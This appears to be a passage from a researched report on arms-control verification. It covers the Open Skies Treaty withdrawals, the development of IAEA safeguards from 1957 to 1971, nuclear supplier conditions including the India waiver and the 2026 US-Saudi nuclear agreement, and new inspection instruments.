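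Other members had no way to stop the withdrawal. They discussed it by video in July 2020, at a conference that the treaty requires whenever a member gives notice of withdrawal (OSCE, *Conference of States Parties to the Open Skies Treaty discusses U.S. intent*, 2020). Two senior House Democrats said that President Trump had broken a law requiring 120 days' notice to Congress. Trump had earlier argued that such a requirement raised constitutional concerns.

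*U.S. Completes Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) also describes a proposal from Peter Jones, a former Canadian negotiator. He wanted the other members to pause the treaty one minute before midnight on 21 November, so that the American withdrawal would not take effect before Joe Biden became president and could cancel it. They did not, and the United States left on 22 November.

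The treaty rested on reciprocal overflights, and the American withdrawal made them unequal. Russia could no longer photograph the United States, but America's allies could still photograph Russia and might pass the images to Washington. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said Russia would stay only if the remaining members promised in writing not to give the United States data from flights over Russia, and to allow flights over all their territory, including any American bases there. Some members replied individually and others did not reply, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021).

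In January 2021 Russia announced that it would begin leaving the treaty. Its foreign ministry said that the United States had used a false pretext and disturbed "the balance of interests" among the members, as The Moscow Times' *The Open Skies Treaty* reports. In May the Biden administration told Moscow that it would not rejoin. President Putin signed the withdrawal bill in June, as Isachenkov reported in *Putin confirms Russian exit from Open Skies Treaty* (2021), and Russia's membership ended on 18 December.

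### The treaty since 2021

Members made more than 1,500 flights between 2002 and 2019, according to the Arms Control Association. They made about 100 a year between 2009 and 2013. The Carnegie Endowment predicted that without Russia the treaty would become largely symbolic, because most of the remaining members are NATO allies with little reason to inspect one another.

The OSCE and the Dutch Treaty Database both list 32 members. NTI's total of 33 is one too high, because 34 states joined and two have left.

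Flights have continued on a smaller scale. In July 2025 a team from Spain, Portugal, Romania and the Benelux countries flew over Bosnia and Herzegovina in a Romanian aircraft. By then treaty flights relied on three aircraft, from Germany, Romania and Turkey, according to the Spanish Defence Staff's *The Spanish Verification Unit Participates in an ‘Open Skies’ Observation Flight* (2025). That October, members discussed procedures and technical standards for flights at the fifth review conference in Vienna, according to Karimkhanov's *Bosnia chairs 5th Review Conference in Vienna* (2025).

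Belarus has stayed in the treaty, although it had shared Russia's quota. At the review conference, its delegate said that the two withdrawals had cut the area covered by 80 per cent. Belarus still has a legal right to observe other members but no practical way to do so. It has no observation aircraft of its own, and when it asked Germany and Romania about using one, they replied that talks were impossible in the current military and political situation, according to the state news agency BelTA (*MFA*, 2025).

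In November 2026 European diplomats told the Financial Times that they were ready to discuss reviving Open Skies with Russia, according to Meduza's *Europe ready to discuss conflict-prevention mechanisms with Russia* (2026). A member can withdraw on six months' notice without anyone's permission, but it can rejoin only if the commission agrees by consensus. SIPRI records that in 2021 Russia, then still a member, warned that it would not accept special procedures to ease an American return. If Russia now applied under the ordinary rules, any of the 32 remaining members, including Ukraine, could block it.

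## IAEA safeguards from single reactors to whole states, 1957–1971

The IAEA had its own inspectors, unlike the members of the Open Skies Treaty, but its authority grew slowly. It first inspected a site in 1962, five years after its founding, at a research reactor in Norway. By 1971 it had a model agreement for inspecting whole states. The table lists the steps. INFCIRC, short for "information circular", is the series in which the agency publishes its safeguards documents.

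| Year | Step | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Ad hoc rules for JRR-3 in Japan | Reports and inspections for one reactor and its fuel |
| 1961 | INFCIRC/26 | Standard rules for reactors under 100 thermal megawatts |
| 1964 | Extension of INFCIRC/26 | Reactors of any size |
| 1965 | INFCIRC/66 | A clearer system for all reactors, with rules on exports of safeguarded material |
| 1966 | First revision of INFCIRC/66 | Reprocessing plants |
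| 1968 | Second revision of INFCIRC/66 | Fuel fabrication plants |
| 1971 | INFCIRC/153 | All nuclear material in the peaceful activities of NPT members without nuclear weapons |

### A weak start

The IAEA's first setback came in 1958, when the United States, its main sponsor, agreed to supply reactors and fuel to EURATOM and to let EURATOM apply its own safeguards. EURATOM was the nuclear organisation of Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany. According to Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997), Sterling Cole, the agency's American director general, protested to President Eisenhower. The American governor on the Board warned that without a compromise "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished". Eisenhower put European integration first, partly to bind West Germany to its neighbours. EURATOM also had a working safeguards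 system, while the IAEA had none.

The deal kept IAEA inspectors out of most of Western Europe until the late 1970s. Fischer thinks it also lost the agency Soviet support, because the Soviet Union distrusted West Germany more than any other country and could no longer hope to see inside the West German nuclear industry. The Soviet Union instead sided with India and other critics of safeguards. In June 1958 the Board voted 17 to 6 against an Indian proposal to postpone setting up a safeguards division.

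Japan and Canada then created a test case because both wanted to bring the Statute's safeguards articles into use. Japan asked the agency for three tonnes of natural uranium for its JRR-3 research reactor, and Canada in effect donated it. Ozga (2001), in *The Principles of Nuclear Control*, a doctoral thesis that draws heavily on Board records, finds strong resistance even to this small step. South Africa doubted that three tonnes justified safeguards. France and India thought raw uranium needed none, and India suggested that Japan simply promise not to misuse it. The Board rejected the staff's first drafts, which would have left the agency too much discretion.

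In January 1959 the Board approved ad hoc rules by 16 votes to 2, with 4 abstentions. According to Carlson and colleagues, the rules specified reports and inspections only until the reactor first sustained a chain reaction. Negotiating new rules for every reactor would have been slow and contentious, so several governors asked the staff for a general system.

### India's objection and the first general rules

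India led the opposition to a general system, objecting mainly that countries importing nuclear technology would have to accept inspectors while the countries with nuclear weapons would not. Many developing countries saw this as a form of colonialism. India also argued that peaceful assistance could feed military programmes through shared know-how, so it made little sense to control civilian reactors and ignore weapons. *Background on IAEA Safeguards Document* (1960), a State Department instruction to American embassies, records that India claimed it would accept safeguards that applied to every country alike.

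India was right that the system would be unequal, since the nuclear-weapon states, the rest of EURATOM and the Soviet Union's allies would all have escaped IAEA inspection. But India also wanted exemptions, such as for equipment and raw uranium, that would have weakened even an equal system. In 1960, India and four other Asian states proposed replacing the draft rules with what Ozga describes as a "non-compulsory, self-administered system".

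The General Conference rejected that idea and let the Board's draft go ahead by 43 votes to 19 (IAEA, 1960). The Board gave final approval in January 1961, with a review due after two years. The new rules, INFCIRC/26, applied to reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat, which at the time meant mainly research reactors. The agency would examine a reactor's design, and the state would keep agreed records, report at least twice a year and admit inspectors.

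The drafters set the frequency of inspections so that the possible error in measuring the material a reactor used or produced between two visits would not exceed 0.2 kilograms of fissile material, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction. Under this formula, a 2-megawatt research reactor running on highly enriched fuel would receive at most one routine inspection a year, and a 100-megawatt graphite reactor at most six.

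A companion document of June 1961 set rules for inspectors. A government could refuse any individual inspector, and the agency had to give at least a week's notice of a routine visit. The government could also choose the inspector's route through the country and send its own officials along. Fischer recalls that many governments were shocked at the idea of foreigners examining what were then their most advanced industries.

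The United States tried to reduce the inequality by offering four of its own reactors for inspection: two research reactors at Brookhaven National Laboratory, an experimental power reactor at Argonne National Laboratory and a small power station in Piqua, Ohio. A 1962 agreement allowed the agency to test its procedures on these reactors, which differed in design. The offer did little to equalise the burden, because the United States chose the reactors, withheld classified data and continued to make weapons elsewhere. Britain later made a similar agreement, but the Soviet Union offered no reactors.

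### Larger reactors and the Soviet change of mind

In June 1963 the Board voted provisionally to extend the rules to reactors of any size, and the Soviet Union voted in favour. The Soviet governor, Vassily Emelyanov, told a startled Board that his country had always considered safeguards the agency's most important task. The Board gave the extension final approval in February 1964.

The extension let the agency inspect the power reactors that Western countries were starting to sell to India and Japan. India did not object, and Fischer suggests this was because it wanted the reactors. The extension also covered successive generations of material. If safeguarded fuel produced plutonium that later fuelled another reactor, the new material came under safeguards too. At the larger reactors, inspectors gained a right of "access at all times".

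Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French nuclear official, attributed the Soviet change to the thaw in relations with Washington after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Another explanation is that the Soviet Union had learned what nuclear assistance could lead to, having helped China towards a bomb before the two countries fell out.

Fischer considers Soviet concern about West Germany's nuclear programme the underlying cause. This is plausible, but in 1963 nobody knew whether IAEA inspectors would ever be allowed into West Germany. Ozga reports that a West German decision to order several American reactors seriously alarmed Moscow, but that decision came late in 1963, after the Soviet vote. In any case, supporting safeguards was easy for Moscow because it did not have to admit inspectors to its own reactors. The inspections it accepted at Stockholm in 1986, by contrast, required it to open its own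 territory.

### Persuasion or coercion

The United States already sent its own inspectors to check the reactors and fuel it had sold abroad. INFCIRC/26 set a common standard under which the IAEA could take over that work. From 1961 to 1963, Kennedy administration officials debated whether to persuade America's customers to accept IAEA inspectors or to use more coercive means. They chose persuasion as the general rule because so many of these countries had misgivings about the agency.

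Coercion also carried a commercial risk, because buyers could threaten to turn to another supplier. In 1956, Canada asked for safeguards on the fuel for a reactor it was supplying to India. India replied that its word was enough and hinted that it might turn to the Soviet Union, and Canada then eased its demands.

In practice the Americans did apply pressure. Fischer writes that every customer except Japan at first objected strongly to the change. These customers were on friendly terms with the American inspectors and feared that the IAEA might send nationals of hostile states. But many supply agreements were due for amendment, and the customers still depended on American nuclear supplies, so they reluctantly accepted the change.

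Japan was the first country to move from American to IAEA inspection, in September 1963, with two large reactors and 11 smaller installations. The handover took years, and American inspectors still made 52 inspections in five countries in 1969. By June 1970, IAEA agreements with 32 states covered 78 reactors and 4 other plants, up from 36 reactors in 11 states six years earlier. The agency's yearly safeguards budget rose from $354,000 in 1965 to almost $1.3 million in 1970.

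### INFCIRC/66 and its gaps

INFCIRC/26 was so convoluted that few people could understand it. A working group rewrote the system within a year, and in 1965 the Board approved the result, INFCIRC/66. The Board extended it to reprocessing plants in 1966 and to fuel fabrication plants in 1968. With the Soviet Union now in favour, no member of the Board voted against any of these steps.

Several governments wanted lighter inspection at some facilities in return for accepting inspection at others. Japan and Switzerland argued that if the agency inspected reprocessing plants, it could relax its checks on reactors. Japan also suggested that two announced visits and one unannounced visit a year should normally satisfy "access at all times". The negotiators kept the right of access for facilities with large amounts of material, but left the procedure for unannounced visits to each state's agreement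 with the agency.

*The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968) contains other limits on the IAEA. The agency could review a plant's design only to make sure that safeguards would work there, whereas INFCIRC/26 had also let it consider whether the plant would serve a military purpose. It had to keep inspections to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards. It needed an explicit decision by the Board to ask a state to stop building or running a plant. A state could have up to 1 kilogram of plutonium or enriched uranium exempted from safeguards, five times the previous limit.

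The biggest gap in INFCIRC/66 was that its safeguards were item-specific, meaning they normally covered only the facilities, equipment and material named in an agreement. A state could legally run an uninspected reactor beside an inspected one.

A state might put safeguarded fuel into a reactor that was not itself under safeguards. If this fuel contained less than 30 per cent of the fissionable isotopes in the reactor, only the same share of the plutonium produced came under safeguards. For example, if the share was 20 per cent and the reactor produced 10 kilograms of plutonium, the agency could safeguard only 2 kilograms.

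### The NPT and West Germany's terms

The NPT closed this gap for its members without nuclear weapons by requiring safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. In return, the treaty promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear-weapon states agreed to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Mexico had already placed all its nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards in 1968, in connection with a treaty banning nuclear weapons from Latin America.

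The Soviet Union cared most about getting West Germany into the treaty, which gave the West Germans a strong bargaining position. Safeguards were so contentious that the joint American and Soviet draft of August 1967 left the article on them blank. West Germany wanted the agency to track the flow of nuclear material with instruments at a few "strategic points" in each plant, rather than let inspectors look around freely. Researchers at its nuclear centre in Karlsruhe developed the method, which was expected to protect industrial secrets and require fewer inspectors.

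American and Canadian delegates had pointed out that safeguarding material at strategic points would restrict inspectors' access. The chairman of one drafting group had warned that nobody could control nuclear material "in a vacuum", without some control over the plants that held it. The Soviet Union also opposed the method, but gave way once the West Germans convinced it that they would not join the NPT otherwise. The treaty's preamble endorsed the principle before anyone had proved that it worked.

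Industrial states also worried about competition, since inspections would burden their nuclear companies but not those of the nuclear-weapon states. The United States and Britain therefore promised to accept safeguards on their own peaceful facilities, except those connected with national security. The Soviet Union refused to do the same.

### How material accountancy works

The West German approach relied on material accountancy, which resembles a bank audit. The agency and the state divide a plant into "material balance areas", sections in which the operator can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. At the end of each period, the operator takes stock and calculates how much material is missing:

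**Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

At most reactors this is easy, because inspectors can count the fuel assemblies. It is much harder at plants that handle material as liquid, gas or powder, where some sticks to pipes and every measurement has a small error. In 1967 the agency tested its methods at a reprocessing plant in West Valley, New York, where ten inspectors tracked ten tons of used reactor fuel. Less than 0.3 per cent of the material remained unaccounted for.

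At a large plant, even that would be too much. Suppose a reprocessing plant starts the year with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000 kilograms in spent fuel, ships 7,950 kilograms and has 240 kilograms left at the end:

200 + 8,000 − 7,950 − 240 = 10 kilograms unaccounted for

If a facility receives 8,000 kilograms of plutonium and the measurements can be wrong by 0.3 per cent, the possible error is 24 kilograms. An honest operator could easily report 10 kilograms missing, while one who had removed 8 kilograms, the amount that counts as a significant quantity, could still report a balance of zero.

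More frequent stocktaking helps, though it interrupts production. With monthly balances, the same plant would process about 670 kilograms per period, and an error of 0.3 per cent would be only 2 kilograms. But a state that removed slightly less than that each month could still collect enough for two weapons in a year. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals, which can reveal that someone has moved material even when the accounts appear to balance.

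The problem was not yet urgent in 1970, when the agency's agreements covered only two pilot reprocessing plants. INFCIRC/153 set the goal of detecting the diversion of "significant quantities" in good time but gave no figure. An advisory group began to turn this phrase into numerical criteria in 1975.

Accountancy appealed to governments because it seemed objective and treated every state alike. In the late 1950s, a minority on a US Atomic Energy Commission committee had instead wanted the intensity of inspection to depend on a state's political orientation, motives and past record. That could have directed more effort to the states most likely to cheat, but it would have required the IAEA to judge its members' intentions.

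### The bargain in INFCIRC/153

In June 1970 a committee open to all IAEA members began drafting the model safeguards agreement for the NPT. It finished in March 1971, after 82 meetings in which 48 states took part. The United States, the Soviet Union, Canada and most of Eastern Europe generally wanted strong rights for inspectors. The two superpowers could ask for these freely, since neither would have to sign such an agreement. West Germany, Japan and other industrial states without nuclear weapons wanted inspections to be limited and predictable.

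The resulting document, INFCIRC/153, covered all of a state's peaceful nuclear material, whether imported or produced at home. In exchange, the agency gave up safeguards on plant and equipment, including reactors, which could themselves be safeguarded under INFCIRC/66.

Routine access became narrower too, and was limited to "strategic points". In a fuel factory, for example, inspectors might be able to measure uranium at the entrance, in the store and at the loading dock, but have no routine right to walk through the production hall. The rule had some protections against abuse. The strategic points had to include every point the agency needed to do its job. Inspectors had much freer access when they first checked a state's declaration of its nuclear material. The agency could also carry out a special inspection elsewhere if the state agreed, or if the Board decided one was urgent and essential.

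The committee also had to decide how far the agency should rely on a state's own accounts. Every state had to run a national system for tracking its nuclear material. Japan proposed that the agency check only whether this system was operating, not whether its findings were correct. The United States and the Soviet Union insisted that inspectors make independent measurements, and Japan and the EURATOM states accepted this. The right to measure independently was probably the most valuable one the agency kept, because without it the agency would mostly have been auditing paperwork.

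Other groups won smaller concessions. Uranium exporters kept inspectors away from uranium concentrate, although states had to report exports and imports of it. States could withdraw material from safeguards for military uses other than explosives, such as submarine reactors, if they followed an agreed procedure. The committee also recommended limiting how much poorer members paid towards safeguards, and the Board agreed.

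The negotiators gave much less thought to secret plants. INFCIRC/153 gave the agency the right and the duty to ensure that safeguards applied to all nuclear material in peaceful activities. Yet the Italian delegation could not conceive of the agency dealing with material that a state had not declared. According to Ozga, American representatives told an IAEA official that the agency did not need to search for secret activities, because the United States would provide information when necessary. This left the agency with little ability to find undeclared programmes, a weakness Iraq later exploited.

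### Special terms for EURATOM and Japan

The five EURATOM members without nuclear weapons refused to ratify the NPT until they knew exactly what inspections they would face. Their ministers wanted EURATOM to apply the safeguards and the IAEA to make only spot checks. The IAEA rejected this because the treaty gave EURATOM no such role.

Under the compromise, signed in April 1973, both organisations inspect. The agreement follows INFCIRC/153 and adds a protocol to coordinate their work and avoid duplication. EURATOM inspectors were to spend more working days at each plant than IAEA inspectors. The five states ratified the NPT in 1975, and their safeguards agreement took effect in February 1977. Disputes over the detailed arrangements for important plants continued until 1979.

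Japan feared that its industry would be at a disadvantage and demanded the same treatment. It received almost identical terms on condition that its national inspection system became as technically effective and independent as EURATOM's. Japan ratified the NPT in June 1976, and its agreement took effect in December 1977.

The IAEA's negotiators maintained that these special terms rested only on technical and organisational grounds. Fischer, a senior IAEA official at the time, calls this "a convenient fiction". The terms were needed to get West Germany and Japan into the treaty. They also preserved some of the inequality that India had complained about, because countries with less bargaining power had to accept the standard agreement.

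At the end of 1995, the item-specific rules of INFCIRC/66 still applied to nuclear plants in India, Israel, Pakistan and Cuba, which had not joined the NPT, and in Algeria, which had joined but had not yet concluded a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

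## Making nuclear supply depend on wider safeguards

States can refuse the Additional Protocol, the optional 1997 agreement that gives IAEA inspectors more information and access than a comprehensive safeguards agreement does. But exporters of nuclear technology can make inspection a condition of sale, and a government that wants a reactor, fuel or an enrichment plant may then accept inspection it would otherwise reject. India may have done so in 1963, when it did not oppose IAEA safeguards on the power reactors it wanted to buy.

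Exporters at first asked for safeguards only on what they sold. Since the 1970s they have increasingly made sales depend on inspection of the buyer's whole nuclear programme.

| Year | Rule | What a buyer without nuclear weapons must accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | NPT | Safeguards on supplied material and on material made with supplied equipment |
| 1978 | First guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group | Safeguards on everything on a common list of exports |
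| 1978 | US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act | Safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, for American exports only |
| 1992 | Revised Suppliers Group guidelines | A comprehensive safeguards agreement, for exports from any member |
| 2011 | Revised Suppliers Group guidelines | The Additional Protocol or an accepted substitute, for enrichment and reprocessing technology |

### From the exported item to the whole country

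In May 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, which used heavy water from the United States (Arms Control Association, *From Rulemaker to Rulebreaker*, 2026). Canada had sought safeguards on this reactor's fuel in 1956 before easing its demands. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a peaceful explosion.

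The main exporters began meeting in London the following year. They included France, which had not joined the NPT, and the Soviet Union. Their meetings grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. It decides by consensus, and its guidelines are not legally binding. In the first guidelines, published in 1978, members agreed to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, but did not ask buyers to open their whole nuclear programmes to inspection.

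In June 1975 West Germany had already agreed to supply Brazil, then outside the NPT, with up to eight power reactors and technology for enrichment and reprocessing. Washington objected but could not stop the sale, because Brazil had found a supplier other than the United States. Safeguards covered the German supplies and any plants Brazil copied from them, but not Brazil's other nuclear work. A few years later, Brazil's armed forces began a secret enrichment programme that inspectors could not visit.

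The US Congress went further than the Suppliers Group in 1978. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act required comprehensive safeguards for American nuclear exports to states without nuclear weapons, even under contracts already signed. It also tightened Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, which governs nuclear cooperation agreements, now called "123 agreements". A partner country must keep American supplies under safeguards permanently and obtain American consent before enriching or reprocessing supplied material. If it tests a nuclear device or violates its safeguards agreement, the United States may demand the supplies back.

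India soon showed the limits of a rule that only one exporter applied. The United States had promised fuel for the Tarapur power station near Bombay, but American law now required comprehensive safeguards, which India would not accept. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead, with safeguards on the station alone. The United States therefore lost a customer without widening inspection in India.

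The Suppliers Group made comprehensive safeguards a common condition of nuclear supply in 1992, a year after inspectors uncovered Iraq's weapons programme. West Germany had adopted the condition in 1990. The new rule exempted earlier contracts, and Russia relied on a 1988 agreement to sell India two more reactors. India, Israel and Pakistan, the states with the most to gain from accepting comprehensive safeguards, still refused them. Most other buyers had already accepted such safeguards under the NPT, so the rule probably did more to keep those buyers under safeguards than to persuade new states to accept them.

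The 2011 revision was the first to set a condition beyond comprehensive safeguards. The United States had spent about a decade campaigning for stricter conditions on enrichment and reprocessing exports, after the discovery of several secret nuclear facilities. Under the new rule, the buyer should have the Additional Protocol in force. Until it does, it may qualify by applying "appropriate safeguards agreements" in cooperation with the IAEA, including a regional arrangement approved by the agency's Board. This alternative suited Argentina and Brazil, which have a joint inspectorate but no Additional Protocol.

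### The waiver for India

In 2008 the United States persuaded the Suppliers Group to exempt India from the 1992 rule. President George W. Bush wanted closer relations with India, and the administration expected American companies to sell it reactors. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and other members held out for stricter terms but eventually gave way, and the group approved the waiver by consensus.

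In return, India separated its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones, offered 14 of its 22 power reactors, including those under construction, for IAEA safeguards, and promised an Additional Protocol. The Arms Control Association (2026) notes that critics consider the version India signed weak. As a state outside the NPT, India did not have to accept the whole model text.

The waiver therefore widened inspection in India while weakening the rule for everyone else. Inspectors gained access to reactors they could not enter before, but India kept eight power reactors and its weapons plants closed to them. India still obtained the trade that the 1992 rule had reserved for states with comprehensive safeguards. American companies were expected to sell India reactors under the deal, but none had done so by September 2026, according to the Arms Control Association.

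### Two agreements in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) accepted much stricter terms in 2009. Its 123 agreement allows the United States to end cooperation if the UAE acquires an enrichment or reprocessing plant. People in Washington call this the "gold standard", and many also use the term to cover the Additional Protocol.

The UAE also secured a promise of terms "no less favorable" than those of other Middle Eastern countries, according to a side document quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* (2026). If one of those countries gets better terms, the UAE can ask for consultations about amending its own agreement.

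Saudi Arabia once seemed likely to accept similar limits. In a non-binding 2008 memorandum, it said it intended to buy nuclear fuel on the international market instead of enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel. But in 2019 its energy minister said the country wanted the "full cycle". The Obama administration and the first Trump administration both sought a 123 agreement, but the talks stalled over enrichment and the Additional Protocol.

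Congress tried to strengthen the American position. A 2019 law bars the administration from submitting a 123 agreement with certain countries that lack the Additional Protocol unless it first sends Congress a report justifying the decision. Marco Rubio, then a senator, had co-written a stricter bill that would have required Saudi Arabia to accept the protocol and give up enrichment and reprocessing, but it failed. In November 2025 the second Trump administration, with Rubio as secretary of state, used the reporting exception.

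The two governments signed a 30-year agreement in July 2026, together with a separate safeguards agreement. It does not require Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol, although 144 states have ratified one.

### What inspectors could do in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 2009. Until 2024, most of its provisions were suspended under an arrangement for states with very little nuclear material. The new bilateral safeguards agreement would add to these obligations, but only at "covered sites", where the two countries carry out nuclear work together. The IAEA would inspect these sites, and its Board must approve the arrangement before the joint work can begin.

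Any conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication or reprocessing under the 123 agreement would have to take place at a covered site. Conversion turns uranium concentrate into the gas that enrichment plants use. Within 180 days, Saudi Arabia would have to give the agency a list of the sites, a description of each building and its contents, and a ten-year plan for its fuel activities. It would update this information every year.

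If inspectors doubted what Saudi Arabia had declared about a workshop beside an enrichment plant, they could enter with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they were already on the site, and sample surfaces for traces of nuclear material. If the visit did not settle the matter, the American and Saudi governments would consult the agency on what to do next.

The agreement helps much less if the suspicious workshop is somewhere else. According to the Arms Control Association's reading, inspectors could not use it to demand entry to undeclared places, as they could under the Additional Protocol. They would have to rely on a special inspection under the comprehensive agreement. The extra rules also appear to leave out uranium mining and milling that Saudi Arabia carries out alone. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) points out that they would not cover future plants built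 outside the 123 agreement either.

### Conflicting accounts of the enrichment terms

The first accounts of the deal appeared before the government released its text. PBS reported that American companies could build an enrichment plant if a joint study found it commercially viable. The Wall Street Journal reported that, if the study's conclusion was unfavorable, Saudi Arabia could still enrich uranium after ten years, alone or with another supplier.

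The text sent to Congress provides for a two-year joint study of enrichment and conversion. After that, Saudi Arabia may enrich uranium covered by the agreement only if both governments consent in writing. Enrichment is limited to 5 per cent uranium-235, but the two governments could raise the limit to 20 per cent after a second study.

The Arms Control Association emphasises that the deal could permit enrichment up to 20 per cent. Richard Nephew, a former American negotiator with Iran, instead emphasises that exceeding the deal's 5 per cent limit requires American consent. *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought* (Nephew, 2026) adds that the study must consider proliferation risk and American national interests as well as the economics.

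Nephew argues that a 5 per cent limit on enrichment would keep Saudi Arabia a reasonable distance from weapons material, if inspectors verify the limit. The distance is shorter than it looks from the percentages, because by Holdren's figures enriching uranium to 5 per cent already takes most of the separation work needed to reach bomb grade.

They also disagree about how well the technology would be protected by a "black box" plant, where American staff would run the centrifuges and keep Saudi personnel away from them. Nephew thinks the agreement in effect requires this, because it bans the transfer of "restricted data", a legal category that includes secret information about enrichment. The Arms Control Association replies that knowledge could leak during the joint study or when Saudi Arabia describes the plant to the IAEA. Saudi Arabia could also seize the plant if relations with Washington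 broke down.

The published text does not make clear whether Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium on its own after ten years. Two side letters remain classified, and the Arms Control Association suspects that one of them contains the waiting period.

### Three judgements of the deal

The Arms Control Association considers the inspection terms inadequate because they focus on diversion of material from known sites. Iraq had shown that a state could build a weapons programme elsewhere. The association sees this as especially important in Saudi Arabia's case because Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that the country would develop a bomb as soon as possible if Iran did.

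Nephew had suggested in July, based on press reports, that Congress should probably seek amendments. After reading the text, he found it much improved. He particularly values the requirements for American participation, which he thinks give the United States an effective veto over Saudi nuclear projects. He still worries about Saudi cheating and about the precedent for other countries.

Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, was more positive. In September he said the agency's powers over enrichment, conversion and reprocessing would be "very, very similar" to those in an Additional Protocol (Murphy, 2026). In November he called the inspection provisions "very satisfactory" (Murphy, *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*, 2026).

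The deal gives the IAEA more access than it has under the comprehensive agreement alone, and Saudi Arabia had refused the protocol for more than a decade. But the deal is clearly weaker than the protocol. Grossi's September comparison covered only sensitive activities, whereas the protocol's main advantage is that it helps inspectors look for undeclared activities. The Arms Control Association has the better argument on that point, and Nephew's own concern about cheating supports it.

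### The review in Congress

The Trump administration submitted the agreement to Congress on 24 August 2026, which started a review of 90 days in session. An ordinary 123 agreement takes effect unless Congress stops it, similar to the "red light" rule for inspections. To stop it, both chambers must pass a resolution of disapproval, which the president can veto. If the president exempts a partner from one of the legal criteria, as with India, the agreement takes effect only if Congress approves it.

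House Democrats introduced a resolution of disapproval in September, according to Zengerle's *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal* (2026). Jeff Merkley led a similar effort in the Senate. Jim Risch, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, had said in November 2025 that any agreement should meet the gold standard. By December 2026 he was defending the Saudi agreement as "safe" and "transparent".

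The Senate was due to vote on 8 December on whether to take up Merkley's resolution. Even a Senate majority was unlikely to stop the agreement, because the Republican-controlled House might not consider the resolution and President Trump would surely veto it, according to WGAU's *Senate vote will test support for Trump’s nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026). On the morning of the vote, the agreement was still set to take effect on 14 December.

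Several obstacles would remain after that date. The two governments must exchange diplomatic notes, and the IAEA's Board must approve the safeguards arrangement. Trump also insists that Saudi Arabia join the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, though the agreement does not require this. AGSI expects the next Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers, could make the agreement harder to carry out.

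### When suppliers can insist

A supplier can insist on wider inspection when it has few competitors, those competitors demand the same terms, and the buyer cannot easily do without the goods. Saudi Arabia has long said it could turn to China or Russia if the United States asked too much (Al-Monitor, 2026). By 2024 it had reportedly approved bidders from China, France, Russia and South Korea for its first two power reactors.

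The United States was still in a stronger position than this list suggests. The Congressional Research Service notes that foreign exports containing American technology may need American consent. This gave Washington influence in the UAE even though a South Korean consortium built the country's reactors, and it could do so again if South Korea won the Saudi contract.

Saudi Arabia had fewer alternative suppliers for enrichment technology. Neither China nor Russia has supplied the country with any, and the 2011 guidelines apply to both. Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, also prefers to sell fuel for a reactor's entire life, so it has a commercial reason not to help customers make their own. The United States could therefore have insisted on the Additional Protocol at least as a condition for enrichment, with less risk of losing the sale to a competitor.

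The administration had reasons to ask for less. It wanted business for American companies and did not want China or Russia to get it. A buyer can hold out for better terms when the supplier badly wants the sale, just as a supplier can when the buyer badly needs it.

The deal also makes it harder for other suppliers to hold to the 2011 rule. Washington could argue that a safeguards agreement approved by the IAEA's Board is an accepted substitute for the protocol. But the words "pending this" imply that the buyer is on its way to adopting the protocol, and the agreement does not commit Saudi Arabia to do so. According to the Arms Control Association, the administration's unclassified assessment does not address the conflict with the guidelines.

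Supply conditions can thus keep particular plants under lasting inspection without establishing a lasting rule. American supplies must stay under safeguards permanently, but an exporter can offer the next buyer easier terms, and existing partners may then ask for the same. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points to the UAE's right to seek revised terms, and to South Korea, for which the United States has already opened the way to enrichment and reprocessing.

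## New instruments and state-wide evaluation under existing safeguards agreements

Exporters can press for wider inspection only while a state wants to buy something from them. The IAEA has also expanded verification under agreements that states had already signed, first by giving inspectors better instruments and later by evaluating each state's nuclear activities as a whole. Governments accepted most of the instruments with little argument, but the state-wide evaluations led to a two-year dispute.

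The discovery of Iraq's weapons programme in 1991 strengthened the case for both changes. In 1995 the Board approved stronger measures that needed no new legal authority, according to *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective* by Larrimore, a former agency official. Measures that did need new authority went into the Additional Protocol two years later.

Besides measurements, cameras and seals, the 1971 model agreement, INFCIRC/153, allows any other objective method that has proved technically feasible. States that signed agreements based on it had therefore consented in advance to instruments invented later.

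### Cameras, detectors and seals

The agency's cameras sit in sealed housings, so tampering leaves traces. Unattended detectors measure radiation between inspections. One new system for centrifuge plants measures how enriched the uranium in each cylinder is and how much uranium-235 the cylinder contains.

Inspectors used to remove the agency's standard metal seal and send it to Vienna to be examined, but they can check its replacement on the spot. The agency also uses electronic seals, which send light through a loop of optical fibre and record when someone opens the loop. By mid-2025 it had installed its newest electronic seal at eight facilities in four states, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). At some storage sites a "laser curtain" detects anyone who enters, so inspectors do not have to seal every cask.

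Some of the newer equipment works partly on its own. Inspectors once had to stand on a bridge above the pond to view the faint blue glow that spent fuel gives off under water. The agency has now authorised a robot that does much of this work, which shortens inspectors' exposure to radiation.

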